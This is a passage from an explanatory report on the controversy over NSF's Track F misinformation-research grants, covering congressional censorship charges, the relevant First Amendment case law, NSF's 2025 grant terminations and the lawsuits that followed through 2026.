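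Even if a platform had used WiseDex to remove posts, the last premise would be hard to prove. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private decision normally counts as state action only if the government coerced it, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was in effect the government's. Government funding alone seldom meets that test. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, decided the same day, staff at a private school said it had fired them for their speech. Public funds made up at least 90% of the school's budget, but the Court found no state action because no official had compelled the firings. A platform that chose to use a Track F tool would be further removed from the government than the school was, because the grant would have gone to the tool's makers, not to the platform.

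The committee's side has a better precedent in *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973). Representative Darrell Issa asked the journalist Lee Fang whether the founders, if they were writing today, might add that "the NSF shall award no grant that abridges speech". Fang replied that "the potential is there" and invoked the principle that a state may not induce or promote private conduct that the constitution forbids to the state itself. The Supreme Court called this principle "axiomatic" in *Norwood*, when it stopped Mississippi from lending textbooks to students at racially segregated private schools. An argument from *Norwood* would challenge NSF's own decision to give the money, so it would not need to treat the platform as an arm of government.

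The claim would require proof that NSF funded the track in order to have lawful speech suppressed. The solicitation's references to prevention and to tools for platforms offer some support for this. But NSF also asked for teaching and public alerts, which add speech, and it imposed no duty on any platform. The Mississippi schools were also already discriminating when the state helped them. Under *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the government may pay for one kind of activity it considers valuable without paying for the opposite kind, which protects most spending on media literacy and fact-checking.

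Armstrong told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that indirect funding lets an administration act against disfavoured topics while avoiding strict scrutiny, the demanding test that courts apply when government restricts speech because of its content. This partly concedes the legal difficulty with the charge, because if he is right, the law has a gap, and a court might well agree that strict scrutiny does not apply to the programme.

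The Supreme Court decided two relevant cases a few months later. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided on 30 May 2024, the National Rifle Association claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its advocacy. The justices unanimously held that officials may criticise a viewpoint and try to persuade others, but may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing it on their behalf. They considered the regulator's power over the companies and whether her words amounted to a threat. NSF does not regulate social media companies. In his opening statement, Jordan accused the White House of pressing Facebook, YouTube and Amazon, but did not mention NSF asking a platform to remove a post.

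*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided on 26 June, was about that kind of White House pressure. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued over officials' contacts with platforms. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not both linked particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials and shown that the same thing was likely to happen again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often acted before the officials spoke. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The ruling shows that a suit over Track F would be hard to bring, because a plaintiff would have to identify a restricted post, show that the platform had restricted it because of a tool NSF had paid for, and explain why this would recur.

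In its brief defence, NSF said that it "does not engage in censorship" and, by Richardson's account, that it did not partner directly with social media platforms. Both statements are compatible with everything in the February 2024 report, so they do not answer its accusation that NSF paid others to build the means of censorship. Eisen came closer to answering it by saying that the First Amendment allows the government to support scholarly research on AI. This is surely correct for research in general and, on the evidence the committee published, for Track F too. Proof that NSF had chosen which claims to flag, or pressed a platform to use a tool, would change the analysis.

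Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over NSF, thought the danger to free inquiry came from Jordan. In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), they compared his investigation to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists and said that researchers, including students, had received death threats from online mobs. They called the report "baseless" but did not discuss any of its documents, though several needed an answer, such as the speaker's notes and the emails about videos.

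The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, is harder to place on either side. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, appeared at the hearing alongside Richardson and said that FIRE had raised concerns about federal funding for AI tools that target speech, including "microaggressions". That example matches an NSF grant to the University of Washington outside Track F. Yet FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* had criticised the committee for subpoenaing academics at Stanford University, because such demands discourage future research on controversial subjects. The same reasoning applies to the subpoena to Wagner, but much less to the subpoena to NSF, since Congress is entitled to know how an agency spends its money.

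Congress could stop the spending without proving a constitutional violation. At the hearing, Massie introduced the text of a one-page bill that would have barred NSF from funding Track F, along with all federal grants for disinformation research and a cybersecurity programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace.

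## The end of federal support, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump turned the censorship charge into federal policy with an executive order, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the previous administration had suppressed Americans' speech under the guise of combating misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, often by pressing social media companies. He barred agencies from spending taxpayers' money on conduct "that would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen", and told the Attorney General to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. The order does not mention NSF or research grants. Read literally, it covers only unconstitutional conduct, which few research grants would involve.

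Three weeks later, on 12 February, the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on what its Republican members call the "censorship-industrial complex". The journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger argued that federal agencies had worked through universities and non-profits to get lawful speech taken down. Nina Jankowicz, who had briefly led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security, called the idea a fiction. NSF also faced pressure from outside Congress. That month Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked the agency for records of any coordination with technology companies. In March the campaign group MRC Free Speech America put Track F on a list of 57 Biden-era censorship initiatives in *Initiative #5* (2025).

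By then Track F had closed to new teams. An NSF spokesman told The Federalist on or before 2 April that the programme "will not be making any awards in the future" and had made none since 2021. The second claim is wrong unless NSF counted the six Phase 2 awards of 2022 as continuations of the first round.

### The policy of 18 April

Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, arrived at NSF on 14 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Four days later, on Good Friday, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan published a statement of priorities, and the agency began terminating awards. The statement was mostly about diversity, and the passage on misinformation research was in the accompanying questions and answers.

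NSF (2025) wrote that it "will not support research with the goal of combating" any of the three kinds of content that Trump had named. The rest of the sentence refers to research that "could be used to infringe on" Americans' protected speech in a way that promotes "a preferred narrative" on major public questions.

Most of this language comes from the executive order, but NSF broadened it. Trump had accused the government of infringing people's rights in the past, whereas NSF applied the accusation to research that *could be used* by anyone to infringe them in future. That standard is much easier to meet, since a platform could misuse almost any finding about how falsehoods spread. NSF appears to have reasoned that a funder should avoid such work because it cannot control how others use the results. Although the sentence could be read as banning only projects that pose this risk, NSF seems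 to have read it more broadly, because elsewhere on the page it listed "misinformation/disinformation" as a type of award it was terminating, with no qualification.

NSF ended the grants under a standard clause in its grant conditions, based on a federal rule that lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Coon and Hagen (2025), in *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*, told researchers at the University of Minnesota that the terminations took effect immediately and that institutions had 30 days to account for their costs. NSF refused all appeals, saying it had not accused anyone of wrongdoing. It also waived the project outcomes reports that researchers normally write for the public, so some of the unfinished work may leave little record.

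### How many awards, and how many on misinformation

Published totals vary widely, mainly because NSF kept terminating awards in weekly rounds. *National Science Foundation Grant Terminations under the Trump Administration* (TidyTuesday, 2025), a dataset that two researchers compiled from reports by affected colleagues, listed more than 1,000 awards by 6 May. The New York Times used a later version of their list in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025). NSF then posted its own list, which COSSA summarised for social scientists in *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025). The most recent figure is in *NSF grant data update* (2026) from Grant Witness, the researchers' tracker.

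| Date of count | Counted by | Awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2025 | DOGE | 402 | $233 million in "savings" |
| Late April 2025 | Nextgov/FCW, from a leaked spreadsheet | about 430 | $328 million |
| 15 May 2025 | Myers, from the researchers' list | over 1,400 | over $1 billion |
| 21 May 2025 | COSSA, from NSF's list | 1,752 | $1.4 billion |
| 16 June 2026 | Grant Witness | not stated | $762 million unspent |

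The first two counts cover almost the same days. DOGE described its 402 awards as diversity grants, while the leaked spreadsheet also included work on disinformation and cybersecurity, which may explain why it lists more awards. DOGE did not explain how it calculated its savings. The last figure is lower than NSF's total because the tracker counts only money that researchers had not yet spent when NSF first disrupted an award, and leaves out awards that NSF has since restored. NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025 (Ross, 2026, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*), so later terminations are harder to count.

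Most of these awards were unrelated to misinformation. NSF's STEM Education directorate, which funds teaching in science and mathematics, lost 839 awards worth $888 million, almost half of the awards on the May list and about 65% of the money. Many had appeared on a list of 3,483 "questionable" projects that Senator Ted Cruz compiled in 2024 as part of a campaign against diversity programmes.

Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* gives the best separate count of misinformation awards. Its reporter found 136 awards worth $93.9 million that the policy might affect, and wrote to every lead researcher. The 28 replies and public posts confirmed 25 terminations worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent. Indicator assumed that the researchers who did not reply had fared similarly and estimated a total loss of around $30 million. That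 is probably too high for the first round, because people who had just lost a grant had more reason to answer. But NSF terminated more awards in the following weeks, and by mid-May Myers was writing of "scores" of awards on online content. Even so, misinformation research made up a small part of what NSF terminated.

### Which Track F awards NSF terminated

Only one Track F termination is well documented, that of the University of Wisconsin–Madison's award for Course Correct, by then called Chime In, which helped journalists show corrections to people who had seen a false claim. In PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison*, the presenter said that NSF had terminated the $5 million award a week earlier and read out the sentence on misinformation as NSF's reason.

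| Award | How the NSF funding ended |
|---|---|
| Course Correct (Chime In) | NSF terminated it on 18 April 2025 |
| Co-Designing for Trust | Reportedly terminated, but already near its end on 2 April |
| ARTT | Ended in 2024 |
| Co-Insights | Ended in 2024 |
| Expert Voices Together | Unclear |
| DART | Two-year agreement from 2022; no termination known |
| Six projects funded only for Phase 1 | Planning awards from 2021, which ended without Phase 2 |

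The entry for DART, which teaches older people to recognise scams, is based on the University at Buffalo's *UB-led team receives $5 million to help older adults spot online scams* (2022). NSF may have extended DART's agreement, as it must have done for Course Correct, whose two-year term would otherwise have ended in 2024.

At least eight of the twelve projects had therefore lost or used up their NSF funding before the policy existed, including WiseDex, the only one designed mainly to help platforms enforce their rules. Wagner's project, the one NSF is known to have cut off, left false posts up. He told PBS Wisconsin that his team acted only when at least three independent fact-checks or studies had found a claim untrue. He had expected the termination after a year and a half of scrutiny from Congress, though NSF's new wording would have covered his project even without that scrutiny.

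Other terminated awards are easily mistaken for Track F ones. MIT led a Track F project, but the award it lost on 18 April was a separate one, Adam Berinsky and David Rand's "Promoting Accurate Information on Social Media". That award was worth $881,188 and had about ten weeks left to run, according to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025).

Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, wrote on 18 April that members of her team and other colleagues were hearing of grant cancellations. The funding programme is known for one of the cancelled grants, an SPRF award (NSF's postdoctoral fellowship in the social sciences) held by Maddy Jalbert, a researcher at the university's Center for an Informed Public, which Starbird co-founded. Jalbert lost the award eight months into its two-year term. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Misinformation’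 Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* quoted both women and noted that the centre had belonged to a partnership that flagged posts to platforms during the 2020 election. Jalbert's own project tested ways to prevent and correct false beliefs.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost an NSF grant for teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, that she had thought the grant was "totally safe" and suspected it was cancelled because its abstract contained the word "misinformation". Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, lost a grant to study how to encourage social media users to verify the sources of their posts. The two newspaper reports do not name the NSF programmes that funded these grants,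 but neither university led a Track F team.

If Fiesler is right, NSF was choosing which awards to end by keyword. Another case also suggests this: Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at Boulder, lost funding for work on evading censorship in China, and guessed that officials had seen the word "censorship" and assumed the worst. NSF also ended a project at the Rochester Institute of Technology to detect AI-generated video, although Congress had told the agency to support this kind of research in the IOGAN Act of 2020. Ending one such award does not break the Act if NSF funds others, but it is hard to explain as a defence of free speech.

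### The White House list

NSF and DOGE said little at the time about who was choosing the awards. In October 2026, the legal group Democracy Forward obtained NSF messages under the Freedom of Information Act that gave more detail. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) focused on Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at the agency. On 19 May 2025, Terrell wrote: "WH just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". He acknowledged that "we already did work on this" but thought NSF had not yet terminated the listed awards. The recipient of his message is unknown, and the list is blacked out in the released copy.

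The messages also suggest that Terrell used a grant list from the Florida governor's office and that he recommended cutting awards in programmes that Congress had required NSF to run.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said the records showed that Kratsios had "tried to mislead Congress, if not outright lie to us". A White House spokesperson replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

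That reply does not fit what he said, because he spoke of the White House as a whole. The spokesperson did not make the better argument that choosing new proposals differs from ending existing awards. The spokesperson also justified DOGE's work at NSF by citing Trump's order on diversity programmes, which does not explain a list about misinformation. The message is strong evidence that someone in the White House picked out individual awards, but it does not show whether NSF then terminated them or whether any belonged to Track F. Course Correct cannot have been among those still waiting, because NSF had cut off its funding a month before.

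### The courts

Researchers who sued had to show that they were in the right court before a judge would consider whether NSF had acted lawfully. Claims for money under a federal contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but does not normally order an agency to resume a project. On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court applied this rule to grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), holding by five votes to four that a district court probably could not order NIH to keep paying grants it had terminated. Urban Milwaukee reported that the ruling put more than $14 million at risk at UW–Madison alone.

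Two broad challenges to NSF's terminations failed at the first stage. A group of states filed *New York v. NSF* on 28 May 2025, with statements from researchers (e.g. *Declaration of Judith Simcox*, 2025). On 1 August, a judge refused a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Organisations representing scientists filed a second suit on 18 June. In their complaint, published by Democracy Forward (2025), they objected that NSF had given a "boilerplate" reason and no notice. In September, a judge declined to block the termination of more than 1,600 awards (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*).

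University of California researchers did better, at least for a time, in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025) in the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin protected researchers who had received form letters with no reason specific to their grant, and those whose awards NSF and other agencies had ended under Trump's diversity orders. NSF restored 114 awards by 30 June 2025. A month later it suspended grants at UCLA, and Lin ruled that the suspensions violated her order.

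The form-letter group mattered more for misinformation research because membership did not depend on the topic. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that part of the order because the district court probably lacked authority to review those terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025). The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), decided on 26 May, reversed it and sent the case back to Lin.

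The appeals court left the diversity part in place because it thought the government had probably violated the First Amendment by trying to suppress views it disliked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). Lin's September 2025 order in *Thakur v. Trump* (2025) described these as favourable views about diversity and environmental justice. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined on 16 November 2026 to hear the administration's appeal over the California grants. That refusal set no precedent. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) said the dispute was about two agencies' cancellations over diversity.

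No court appears to have decided whether NSF's policy on misinformation research is lawful. Some misinformation researchers in California may have regained their awards for a few months under the form-letter order, but the University of California led none of the Phase 2 teams in Track F.

A July 2026 ruling in Massachusetts may be more useful to the researchers whose misinformation awards NSF ended. Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* reports that a federal judge barred the administration from canceling grants already awarded on the basis of a later change of policy. *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants* (Gillies, 2026) put the sums at stake across the government in the billions. The argument applies to awards on any subject, and NSF cited a change of policy when it ended the misinformation awards. It is not clear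 that the ruling will return money to any of the researchers.

### Protecting speech or penalising a viewpoint

The administration argues that the government had used researchers as proxies to restrict what people could post, and that withdrawing the money therefore protects speech. Nobody has a right to a grant, and a funder may decide that a line of work is a poor use of public money. The administration's worry also had some basis, because NSF paid to plan WiseDex, a tool that platforms could have used to remove lawful posts.

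The censorship charge is a weak description of the awards NSF terminated. Myers found no evidence that any of the studies had led to censorship, and the abstracts that The New York Times reviewed did not call for it. Indicator likewise found no project that appeared to work directly with a platform to remove content. Several projects would have added speech or helped people check it for themselves, and ending Course Correct did not restore anyone's posts.

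The opposing claim is that NSF penalised a viewpoint. Its rule excludes research "with the goal of combating" misinformation rather than all research on the subject, so a study arguing that the danger is exaggerated could still qualify while one testing corrections could not. That resembles the selective treatment the Ninth Circuit objected to in the diversity cases, though imperfectly, because agencies routinely choose among projects by their goals and a wish to correct false beliefs is not obviously a political opinion. Indicator counted 174 awards mentioning misinformation or disinformation during Trump's first term and 207 under Biden, so it is hard to treat the whole field as one party's project. The viewpoint claim is stronger against terminating awards midway than against refusing new ones, because reviewers had already approved the work and NSF did not allege that it had gone wrong.

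The dispute has since widened to whether NSF will fund social science at all. In November 2026 researchers sued over the agency's plan to phase out the office that provides 64% of US funding for social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. If the plan goes ahead, reversing the misinformation policy would do less to revive the field.

### The Convergence Accelerator after Track F

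The Convergence Accelerator had moved on from misinformation well before 2025. Each year's tracks were a single cohort. The last national call appears to have been the one for 2023, which covered Tracks K, L and M, on water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by biology. NSF then planned to expand the programme to ten US regions over three years.

It is unclear how much of that plan survived. NSF's Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate, which runs the Accelerator, had lost 46 awards worth $62.2 million by the time of Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, but those awards came from several programmes. NSF does not seem to have announced a new national cohort or the Accelerator's closure.
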